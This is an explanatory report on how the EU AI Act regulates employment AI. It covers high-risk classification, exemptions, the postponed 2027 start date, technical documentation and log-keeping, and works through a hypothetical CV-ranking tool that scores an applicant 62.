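# Explainability, auditability and human oversight of employment AI under the EU AI Act

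## What employment AI does and how the AI Act regulates it

Employment AI is software that helps employers recruit, evaluate, manage or dismiss people by inferring something about them from data, such as how well a CV fits a vacancy or how reliably a worker turns up for shifts. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies most of this software as high-risk. Firms that sell a high-risk system must document it, test it and design it so that users can understand its output. Employers that use one must assign competent people to oversee it. These duties have not started yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

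The EU justifies regulating employment AI partly by what is at stake for people and partly by the opacity of AI systems. *Recital 57*, one of the numbered reasons at the front of the law, cites the effect on people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. *AI Act*, an overview by the European Commission, the EU's executive, adds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a particular result, which makes it hard to judge whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged, for example in a hiring decision.

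### From job advert to dismissal

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked examples to help firms classify their AI tools, covers nearly every stage of working life. The examples are hypothetical, but they give a fair idea of the range of uses.

Employers use some tools before anyone has applied. A system can choose which social media users see a job advertisement based on their browsing patterns and criteria such as age or education, and the people it leaves out may never learn of the vacancy. Other tools search professional networks and CV databases for possible candidates. Once applications arrive, ranking software compares each CV with the job description, or with data on past hires, and returns a score, a rank or a label. Assessment software grades written or spoken answers in an online test and ranks the applicants for interview. Background-check tools combine employment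 records, financial data and online activity into a risk rating, and an applicant with a bad rating may be excluded before a human opens the file.

Employers also use these techniques on staff after hiring. A retailer's scheduler ranks workers for each shift on punctuality, no-shows and managers' ratings, and lower-ranked workers get less important and possibly fewer shifts. A law firm assigns client matters using a score based on billed hours, turnaround times and speed in answering email. An online tutoring platform's system suspends a tutor's account for a month when the tutor's score stays under 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks, and closes the account permanently if low ratings persist. The European Commission counts this as termination because the tutors can no longer take on lessons, even though they are self-employed and so not dismissed in the ordinary sense.

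Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, as The Brussels Times reported in *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. These figures count every business use, including image generation, so the share of firms that apply AI to candidates or staff is presumably much smaller.

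In a hypothetical case, an employer with two vacancies and 400 applicants buys a ranking tool from a software firm. The tool gives each applicant a score, and the employer shortlists everyone who scores 70 or more. One applicant scores 62 and receives a rejection. This case closely resembles the first entry on the Commission's page, a job-matching tool whose scores are a primary input to the decision even though recruiters can override them.

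### Tiers, roles and duties

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers by the harm they could do. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. High-risk systems are lawful but heavily regulated, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as making clear to people that they are talking to a chatbot. The Act barely regulates the rest. A tool is high-risk if its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker specifies, is listed in the Act's Annex III and no exception applies.

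Nearly all the duties fall on two roles, the provider and the deployer. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under their own authority. In the example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. An employer that built a ranking tool for itself would be both, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

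This split creates a practical difficulty because the software firm that knows how the tool works never deals with the applicant, and the employer that rejects the applicant may never see the model. Many of the Act's requirements are meant to get information from one to the other. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system that the provider must meet, and Article 26 covers the deployer. The one-line summaries below draw on the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26* and, for data and documentation, on the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

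| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and keeps doing so throughout the system's life. |
| 10, data | The provider trains, validates and tests the system on data that meet the Act's quality criteria. |
| 11, technical documentation | The provider writes a file from which authorities can judge whether the system complies. |
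| 12, record-keeping | The provider builds the system so that it keeps logs, meaning automatic records of events while it runs. |
| 13, transparency | The provider makes the output interpretable to the deployer and supplies instructions for use. |
| 14, human oversight | The provider designs the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it. |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The provider tests all three and tells the deployer what levels to expect. |
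| 26, deployers | The employer follows the instructions, assigns competent overseers, checks the input data it controls, monitors the system, keeps the logs for at least six months, and informs workers and candidates. |

### Interpretable, explained, auditable

People often use "explainable" for three properties that come apart quickly in the example.

Suppose the ranking tool is a points sheet: so many points for each year of relevant experience, so many for a required certificate, all added up. A recruiter can take the rejected applicant's form, redo the sum and get 62. That is an interpretable model, one whose own structure a person can read and follow from input to output. Now suppose the tool is a large neural network. Nobody can follow the route from the CV to 62, so the model is opaque. (A points sheet can be opaque too, if the provider keeps it secret.)

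An explanation is an account of a particular output. With the neural network, the provider may add a separate method that runs after the model has produced a score and reports, for instance, that a gap in employment lowered it by nine points. This is a post-hoc explanation, and it can be wrong about the model. The gap may have hardly mattered, and something else on the CV may have lowered the score, but the recruiter would find the explanation just as plausible. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output.

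A system is auditable if an outsider can later check what it did, why, and how it affected different groups. That depends on the model and on how it is used, including which records the employer keeps. An employer that uses the points sheet but deletes all 400 applications the week after hiring has an interpretable model but leaves almost nothing to audit. An employer that uses the neural network but keeps the inputs, scores, model version and final decisions has a system that is easier to audit. An inspector could rerun the applications and, with data on applicants' sex, compare how often women and men reached 70, although it would still be hard to find out why the network gave those scores.

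Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". It does not mention interpretable models, and the instructions have to describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output only "where applicable". This wording does not rule out a neural network, as long as the employer can properly interpret an output such as 62.

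### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts apply from different dates. The high-risk rules for employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but preparations were incomplete. Providers were supposed to have harmonised standards to work from. These are technical specifications, and authorities presume that a provider who follows them complies with the matching parts of the Act. The Commission requested the standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. One standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Member states were also late in setting up their enforcement authorities.

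The response was Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The Commission had proposed that the start date depend on its own later finding that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, rejected that and set fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include employment, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under EU safety legislation. Employers can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will start then whether or not the remaining standards exist.

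Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. This rule applies to the system's type and model rather than to each individual copy. According to Recital 39 of the amendment, a provider that lawfully supplied at least one unit before the start date can keep supplying the same type and model without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same.

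If the software firm in the example first sold its ranking tool in 2026 and does not change the design, then on a plain reading the high-risk requirements would not apply to the tool even when an employer buys it in 2029. The employer would not have the Article 26 duties either, because the exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers.

The size of this gap depends on what counts as a significant change. Recruitment software changes often, but neither Article 111(2) nor recital 39 mentions retraining a model on new data. The law firm Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), paraphrases the trigger as substantial modification. However, the Act defines that term separately and Article 111(2) uses different words, so the two tests may differ. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changes,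 while private employers have no such deadline.

### What already binds employers

The ban on inferring emotions at work has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(f), quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace under the AI Act*, forbids marketing or using AI to infer a person's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety purposes. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data such as facial images, so the obvious target is software that infers boredom or stress from an employee's face. Article 111(2), which treats older systems more leniently, does not exempt them from the ban.

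The AI Act's chapter on penalties has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. But about a year after the Act's bans on certain AI practices began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them, and described the power to enforce them as highly scattered. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

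Employers also have an AI literacy duty that covers every AI system they use, high-risk or not, so the employer in the example already has this duty towards its recruiters. The 2026 amendment weakened the duty from ensuring a sufficient level of literacy to taking measures to support its development. Under Article 4, employers need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. As the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes, the Act has also required since 2 August 2026 that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, which matters for a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. EU data protection law applies to the personal data throughout, regardless of when the AI Act's provisions take effect.

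The duties to tell workers, their representatives and candidates that they are subject to a high-risk system are in Article 26, so they do not apply until December 2027. Until then, Article 26 does not oblige the employer to tell the applicant who scored 62 that a ranking tool was involved. The Act's right to an explanation is not in the postponed sections.

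## Which employment tools are high-risk, and why

An employer will have to tell a rejected applicant about a ranking tool only if the tool is high-risk. The provider determines this before putting the tool on the market, using the test in Article 6 of the Act. The provider checks, in order, whether the product is an AI system, whether its intended purpose appears in point 4 of Annex III, which covers employment, and whether one of four exemptions applies. The exemptions do not apply to tools that profile people.

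The Act's wording leaves a lot open at each step. The fullest guide to it is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May after an initial deadline in February, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, but it does not appear to have done so by early December. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), an account of a meeting with member states on 18 November, does not mention the guidelines, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) does not list their adoption among the developments up to 24 November. The readings below therefore follow the draft,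 and the final version may change them.

Even final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard nevertheless expects national authorities to follow them.

### What the tool is for

Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Some HR software does not. If a recruiter decides how many points each criterion is worth and a spreadsheet adds them up, the software arguably infers nothing and falls outside the Act. If the provider derived the points from data on past hires, the software is much more likely to count as AI, even though the recruiter would see the same form.

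The next step is to identify the tool's intended purpose, which Article 3(12) defines by what the provider writes about the product, including the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A carelessly worded brochure can therefore make a tool high-risk. If a provider markets a text-analysis assistant for business in general and does not consistently exclude hiring, the European Commission counts hiring among its purposes, particularly where that use is feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding HR use in the terms of service is not enough to exclude hiring if the provider's own examples show a recruiter shortlisting candidates.

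Some providers will clearly exclude hiring as a use in all their materials. An employer that screens CVs with such a product anyway changes the product's intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties under Article 25(1).

### Recruitment and selection

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people. It mentions placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates, but the European Commission does not treat these as a complete list. The Commission interprets recruitment as starting when an employer begins looking for possible applicants and ending when the worker is hired, so checks on someone hired provisionally still count. Selection includes choosing self-employed people, for example when an online platform ranks service providers for its customers.

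A tool "evaluates" candidates if it appreciably influences the decision, for instance by placing some applicants higher on a list, even if it does not settle the outcome. Software that displays an applicant's employment history unaltered may fall outside point 4(a) because it does not assess suitability.

The system described earlier that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement is high-risk, but a system that places the same advertisement on an engineering website because of the site's content is not, since anyone who visits the site can see it. Targeting may also fall outside the high-risk category if it follows directly from a genuine requirement of the job. Advertisements that present the employer as an attractive place to work are outside the category too, unless they relate to a specific vacancy.

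Whether a tool is high-risk also depends on who controls it. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, but a jobseeker's own app that ranks vacancies by fit is not, even if the ranking works the same way. This is because the jobseeker decides to use the app and only the jobseeker receives the results. The Commission also treats tools that help candidates tailor their CVs to a vacancy as not high-risk.

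### Managing people at work

Point 4(b) applies after hiring. It covers systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination; to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits; or to monitor and evaluate performance and behaviour.

Whether a shift-allocation system is high-risk depends on its inputs. The retailer's scheduler described earlier is high-risk because it ranks workers on their behaviour. It also lowers the priority of workers who decline certain offers, and a low rank can reduce their variable pay. A scheduler would not be high-risk if it considered only the hours workers had marked as available, or if it gave forklift work to people with a forklift permit. A system that assigns a delivery to the nearest courier generally would not be high-risk either. In its draft, the European Commission asks whether the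 criterion concerns the worker as a person or an external fact that prevents the work from being done. It adds that a neutral criterion must not be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. Availability looks like a harder case than the draft suggests, because people who care for children or relatives tend to be available for fewer hours.

Point 4(b) covers managerial decisions that affect the terms of the working relationship, such as refusing leave or significantly changing someone's regular hours, but not moving a lunch break within an assigned shift. By the same test, a ride-hailing system that cuts a driver's pay multiplier after poor passenger ratings is high-risk. A food delivery system that suggests areas where demand will be high is not high-risk, as long as couriers can ignore the suggestions without penalty and the platform keeps no record of who did.

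Point 4(b) of the Act uses the phrase "monitor and evaluate", but the Commission treats the two as alternatives, so the point can cover a system that only monitors. A monitoring tool may fall outside point 4(b) if it supports workers in their tasks and only they receive its output. One example in the draft is software that compares a worker's sales with the company average and shows the result only to that worker. The exclusion would not apply if the software also sent the comparison to a manager. Systems that an employer uses exclusively for safety, or to comply with an external legal duty such as logging financial transactions, also fall outside point 4(b).

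### The four exemptions

A tool with a purpose listed in point 4 can avoid the high-risk class if it meets any one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The provider does not have to prove separately that the tool is harmless. However, the European Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also reads them in light of their rationale that an exempt tool does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

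| Condition in Article 6(3) | Employment tool that qualifies | What would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register and reports "confirmed" or "not confirmed" | Scoring or ranking, or labelling material as more or less useful |
| (b) Improving a completed human activity | Improves the wording of promotion reports after managers have finished them | Changing a rating or recommendation |
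| (c) Detecting decision-making patterns | Looks for inconsistencies in anonymised records of past hiring decisions | Working out criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Preparatory task | Compiles attendance records into monthly reports for managers | Producing a recommendation or evaluation in a particular case |

Whether a tool that writes job descriptions is high-risk depends on what it does beyond drafting. A tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks, qualifications and skills into text can come under point 4(a), because a job description affects who applies. The Commission exempts it, however, because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that also compares CVs with the description it has written and recommends candidates is high-risk. Even without the CV function, it would be high-risk if it chose the required qualifications itself from a general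 account of the job. Those requirements strongly influence who can succeed, and a tool that bases them on earlier recruitment may repeat past discrimination.

The draft is less clear about CV databases. It exempts a system that recognises and organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. (The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the point on preparatory tasks.) Yet it classifies as high-risk a sourcing tool that shortlists profiles that match a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience. A recruiter who searches the organised database for five years' experience also gets a list of matching people. Presumably the difference is that the sourcing tool identifies the candidates itself, but a database with a good search function could do nearly the same.

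A tool that falls outside Annex III needs no exemption. The Commission says, for example, that point 4(a) does not cover a tool that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements using terms that experts have reviewed. The provider of an exempt tool, however, has to document why the exemption applies and why the tool does not profile people. When the draft came out, Article 6(4) also required the provider to register the tool in an EU database, and the Commission encouraged employers to check the database before buying. Authorities can reassess the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a tool to avoid the high-risk rules.

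### Profiling removes the exemption

A tool within Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Under that definition, profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

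The ranking tool in the hypothetical case meets all three elements. It processes CVs automatically, the CVs contain personal data, and the score evaluates how well a person suits the job. The tool would not be exempt even if the software firm described the scoring as preparation for the recruiter's decision.

Grouping people by age, sex or height is profiling only if the system goes on to predict or judge something about them. The rule can also protect people other than applicants. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool looks for deviations from an employer's usual hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The pattern detection alone could qualify for the exemption under condition (c), but the tool is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

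In most employment cases, the profiling rule and the narrow reading of the exemptions lead to the same result. Even without the profiling rule, a tool that evaluates an individual applicant would usually fail the four conditions for exemption, because its output is meant to influence the decision. The rule mainly means that authorities don't have to argue about how much influence the output had.

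### Why a human decision does not change the class

According to the European Commission, an employment tool can be high-risk even if a recruiter always makes the final decision. Classification depends on the intended purpose, and a tool for ranking applicants has the same purpose whether or not a person approves the ranking. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, also warns employers that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even when a human has the final say.

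A rule that human approval takes a system out of the high-risk class would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the Act. The oversight duty in Article 14 would then apply mostly to systems that nobody was checking, and a provider could avoid the other high-risk duties too by adding an "approve" button.

Human involvement can still help to show what kind of task the tool performs. Managers who use the writing assistant in the table choose their ratings and draft their reasons before the software edits the text, which is evidence that it only improves finished work. The recruiter with the ranking tool, by contrast, starts from the tool's score. In practice, a provider has a better case when the person makes the assessment first and the tool works on the result.

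Several of the Commission's examples involve human review that changes little. Drivers on the ride-hailing platform can appeal against their pay, but appeals rarely succeed. A public administration lets newly qualified teachers and doctors appeal against the posts a system assigns them, but its staff rely on the system's list for the final placements. However, the provider has to classify the tool before anyone uses it, so it cannot observe how much a particular employer will defer to the tool. A cautious provider would assume that busy recruiters will follow the scores.

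### Split systems and agents

A provider can't avoid the high-risk class simply by dividing the ranking tool into modules, because the European Commission assesses the whole configuration. Suppose one module converts CVs into tables, a second compares the tables with the job description, and a third sorts the results. If their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, they count as one high-risk system. The first module then loses its exemption, even though it looks like a narrow procedural task on its own.

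The Commission extends this to agentic AI, meaning systems that coordinate and carry out a chain of actions. Suppose one agent finds candidates, a second scores them and a third books interviews with those who pass. The first two clearly contribute to selection, but the draft is inconsistent about the third. One passage allows exemptions for functions that are separable and do not feed into the decision. Another suggests that a function loses the exemption if it is part of an interconnected system, such as an agentic one. The first reading seems better because the Commission exempts a stand-alone interview scheduler, which does the same job. Still, a provider that sells all three agents together could not safely rely on that reading.

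### Why employment is on the list

The European Commission classifies CV-sorting software as high-risk, along with AI safety components in transport and robot-assisted surgery. A ranking tool cannot physically injure anyone, so strict rules for it must be justified by other kinds of harm.

Employment tools are classed as high-risk partly because they can affect people's livelihoods, a concern recital 57 emphasises. The Commission describes recruitment and selection as the main entry point into the labour market, so a mistake there can affect the rest of a person's career. The effects of decisions after hiring can also accumulate. If a system keeps giving the complex or visible assignments to the same people, their colleagues may never get the experience they need for promotion.

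An employer knows the job requirements, the labour market and a good deal about each candidate, while a rejected applicant knows little beyond their own CV and the decision. The Commission cites this imbalance and the employer's greater power as reasons to protect applicants.

Recital 57 also warns that employment systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women, certain age groups, people with disabilities, or people of certain ethnic origins or sexual orientations. If an employer mostly hired men in the past, a model trained on those hires may give higher scores to CVs that resemble theirs, even without data on applicants' sex. Audits would have to establish how often real tools do this.

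EU equality law already prohibits discrimination in hiring, but discrimination can be hard to prove when the reasons for a decision are hidden. In the Feryn case (C-54/07), the Court of Justice held that an employer's discriminatory statements about prospective employees amounted to discrimination, even without a formal recruitment procedure. A ranking tool may produce only a number, with no such statements to use as evidence. If the applicant who scored 62 is a woman who suspects that the tool favours men, she would need to know how the other 399 applicants scored and which of them were women. She has no access to those data, and the employer may not have linked applicants' scores to their sex. The Commission considers that existing law offers some protection but does not adequately address such problems.

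Most of these reasons also apply to human recruiters, who can reject people unfairly and often don't explain why. The argument for additional rules on AI is therefore strongest where AI makes the problem worse. A biased tool can repeat the same error at every employer that buys it, not just in the vacancies one recruiter handles. An opaque model may also leave the employer with nothing to report except a score, whereas an employer can at least ask a recruiter to explain a decision, even if the answer may not be honest.

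### Is the class too wide?

The law firm Osborne Clarke warned in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the exemptions from the high-risk class could be narrower than many providers expect. Some of the Commission's choices do extend the class. For example, it reads "monitor and evaluate" as alternatives, so a tool need only do one of them, and it counts any tool that appreciably influences a hiring decision.

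A more basic objection is that Article 6 classifies a tool by its purpose, regardless of any evidence that it works fairly. A software firm that could show its ranking tool selected women and men at equal rates would have the same duties as one that had never checked. A small, easily understood model is also in the same class as a large neural network if both rank applicants.

The European Commission replies that only a limited set of uses is high-risk, that the list in Annex III is exhaustive, and that classifying a use as high-risk does not ban it. Point 4(b) leaves out ordinary day-to-day management, and the exemptions cover much routine administration. The Act provides for an annual review of the list, and the Commission can add or remove uses, or amend the exemptions, if certain conditions are met.

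This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about fair tools. A firm can only show that its tool selects women and men at equal rates if it has tested the tool and kept the results, and the high-risk rules require much the same work, so exempting tools that had proved fair would save less effort than it seems. The answer is less convincing for the small, easily understood model, which largely lacks the opacity that helps to justify special rules for AI. Its unfair effects on applicants could still be just as serious, though, and an employer can apply a simple but biased formula to thousands of people.

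The high-risk class may also turn out narrower in practice than in the text of the Act. Providers assess their own tools, and a provider that claims an exemption avoids nearly all the high-risk duties for itself and its customers. An authority can correct a wrong claim, but only if it examines the tool.

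## Technical documentation and logs

Once the software firm accepts that its ranking tool is high-risk, it has to produce two kinds of record. Before selling the tool, it writes the technical documentation, a file on how the tool works and how well it performs. It also has to build the tool to log events while employers use it. Anyone who wants to know why an applicant scored 62 needs both, because the log records which version gave the score and the file describes how that version worked. According to Recital 71 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, authorities need these records to assess compliance, and providers need them to monitor the tool after sale.

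### The file, item by item

The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to complete the technical documentation before the tool goes on the market and to keep it up to date afterwards. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the nine items it must contain at minimum, which the 2026 amendment left unchanged. The details of the ranking tool below are invented to show what each item would involve.

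Item 1 is a general description of the tool, including its intended purpose, its version and how that relates to earlier versions, the hardware and software it works with, the user interface and the instructions for use. The firm might write that the tool ranks applicants for office jobs by how well they fit a job description, and that it reads CVs from the employer's applicant database.

Item 2, on how the firm built the tool, is the longest. The firm must explain the general logic of the algorithm, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and how much the different parameters matter. If the firm trained the model to predict which applicants past recruiters had invited to interview, a reader of the file could see that a score of 62 measures resemblance to earlier invitees, which may have little to do with how well someone would do the job.

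The firm must also record any trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's requirements. If it tried a points sheet and then chose a neural network because the network predicted invitations better, that decision arguably belongs in the file. An inspector can then question the firm's written reason, though Annex IV does not require the firm to choose the model people can read.

The data part of item 2 covers where the training data came from, how the firm selected and cleaned them, and who labelled them. In this case the labels are past decisions by recruiters at client companies, so they include any bias in those decisions. Discarding CVs with missing dates during cleaning may exclude many people who took time out of work. Providers that build on another company's model must describe that model as well, though they may not have the information to do so.

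Item 2 also covers testing. The file must contain the metrics, the main characteristics of the test data, an account of potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Other parts cover cybersecurity, computing resources and the measures to help recruiters interpret and oversee the scores. If the firm plans to retrain the model every quarter, it can describe the retraining as a pre-determined change.

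Under item 3 of Annex IV, the firm states the tool's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for particular groups. If the tool agrees with past recruiters' decisions in 84% of test cases overall, but in 86% of cases for men and 79% for women, the firm records those figures in the file. Annex IV sets no maximum for the gap, so the firm has to judge whether the gap is compatible with the rest of the Act and with equality law.

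Item 4 covers whether the metrics are appropriate, which matters for this tool. If past recruiters favoured men, a model that copied their decisions perfectly would score 100% for both sexes. The firm would therefore also need to report another metric, such as how often women and men reach a score of 70.

Providers need sensitive data to produce figures for some groups. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in the 2026 amendment, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

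The remaining items are shorter:

- Item 5 describes the risk management system.
- Item 6 lists relevant changes over the tool's life. Without it, a version number in a log would mean little to an outsider.
- Item 7 names the harmonised standards the firm has applied. A firm that has applied none must describe in detail how it met the requirements instead.
- Item 8 is a copy of the declaration of conformity, in which the provider states that the tool complies.
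- Item 9 explains how the firm will evaluate the tool's performance after sale.

Smaller providers may supply this documentation in simplified form, on a template that the Commission must draw up. The 2026 amendment extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises. The *Technical documentation guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, gives worked examples.

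The technical documentation is for the authorities, and the employer receives the instructions for use. The Act gives a rejected applicant no right to read either document.

### Managing risk and quality

Article 9 requires the process that item 5 describes. The provider has to identify risks from the tool's intended use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. After reducing those risks, it tests the tool against metrics it set beforehand and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It repeats these steps as data come in from customers.

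One risk of the ranking tool is that it marks people down for gaps in employment, which would hurt parents and people who have been ill. The firm could remove the gap as an input, although the model might still infer it from dates. A foreseeable misuse is that an employer rejects everyone who scores under 70 without looking at their applications. A warning in the instructions would help a little, but requiring the recruiter to open a sample of low-scoring applications before confirming the rejections would probably help more.

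Article 17 requires the provider to have written quality management procedures, covering matters such as who approves a new version, how staff handle data, how they report serious incidents and which managers are accountable. A technical file that accurately describes version 4 can be useless a year later if nobody is responsible for updating it for version 5.

The 2026 amendment lightened this duty mainly by letting small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked enterprises meet certain elements in a simplified way. Previously, only microenterprises had this option. Article 17 already required the quality management system to be proportionate to the size of the provider's organisation, and the amendment added only that this applies in particular to small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps. The amendment also replaced a planned compulsory template for the post-market monitoring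 plan with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties start.

### A log entry for the applicant who scored 62

The Act's logging requirements are much less detailed than the documentation requirements in Annex IV. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. Article 12 also lists compulsory fields, including the identity of the people who check the results, but only for remote biometric identification systems.

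The Act therefore does not name any field that a hiring tool must log. But the log cannot easily serve the three purposes without some fields, which the table marks as implied. The other fields in the table are good practice.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time and case | 14 March 2028, 10:42; application 217 | Implied |
| Model version | 4.2.1 | Implied |
| Vacancy and settings | Job description, second version; standard weighting | Implied |
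| Input | Reference to the CV and form | Implied |
| Copy of the input | The CV and form as submitted, with the data the tool extracted, including a 14-month employment gap | Good practice |
| Output | Score 62, rank 97 of 400 | Implied |
| Cutoff | 70, set by the employer on 1 March | Good practice; implied if the tool applies it |
| Explanation shown | "Gap in employment: minus 9" | Good practice |
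| What the recruiter saw | List sorted by score, with a line under 70; CV not opened | Good practice |
| What the recruiter did | Recruiter 07 rejected all 362 applicants below the line in one step | Good practice |
| Time spent | Four minutes on the list, none on this application | Good practice |

The good-practice fields have some support in published guidance. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and users' changes, and defining who may read the logs. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It recommends instead naming a reviewer, specifying that person's authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and the escalation route, and recording what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

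The Act least clearly requires the log fields that are most useful for checking human oversight. With the entry above, an inspector in March 2029 could rerun the application on version 4.2.1 and check that it still scores 62. The inspector could also see that the recruiter rejected 362 people in four minutes, about two thirds of a second each, and never opened this CV. With only the implied fields, the inspector could probably confirm the score if the employer still had the CV, but could not tell whether a person had considered the application.

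Logged times and clicks are personal data about the recruiter, and an employer that used them to evaluate its recruiters could end up with a second high-risk system. Another problem is that the Act makes the provider keep documents and logs but does not expressly require it to keep a working copy of every old version of the model. If the provider has deleted the version that scored an application, nobody can rerun that application. This hardly matters for a points sheet, because the inspector needs only the list of points to recalculate a score, but a written description of a neural network is not enough. An employer that wants to defend its decisions should get the provider to agree in the contract to keep old versions.

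### Who keeps what, and for how long

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, quality management documents, declaration of conformity (Article 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Logs under the provider's control (Article 19) | Provider | Six months |
| Logs under the employer's control (Article 26(6)) | Employer | Six months |
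| Recruiters' notes and decisions outside the tool | Employer | None in the AI Act |

The minimum retention period is much shorter for logs than for documents, but Article 26(6) and the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* both require a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose. An employer that always deletes logs at six months may therefore be deleting them too soon.

Both articles also apply only to logs under the party's own control. If the ranking tool runs on the software firm's servers, the firm may hold nearly all the logs, and the employer may have only a list of scores. The employer could lose even that list when it cancels its subscription. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, says that relying on a vendor's logging alone is fragile because the system often outlives the contract. Regularly exporting the logs to the employer would solve this.

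The employer might delete the log entry for application 217 on 14 September 2028, as soon as the six months are over. If the applicant complains the following March, the file will still show how version 4.2.1 performed for women and men in the provider's tests. But the records of the score, the cutoff and the recruiter's four minutes will be gone, along with the other 399 scores needed to compare how the employer treated different groups. The employer will also no longer be able to show that it had a good reason for the rejection.

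How much this matters depends partly on national time limits. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to assert a discrimination claim in writing, so six months of logs would cover most cases. In France, the limit for suing over discrimination at work is five years from its discovery, so an employer that deleted its logs after six months would destroy the evidence long before a claim expired.

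Keeping everything for five years may breach the GDPR, which forbids keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than its purpose requires. Under Article 26(6) itself, data protection law prevails where it provides otherwise. An employer can still comply with both sets of rules if it can explain why it needs each field and for how long. Defending legal claims is a recognised reason for keeping data, but it does not justify keeping every CV indefinitely in case someone sues.

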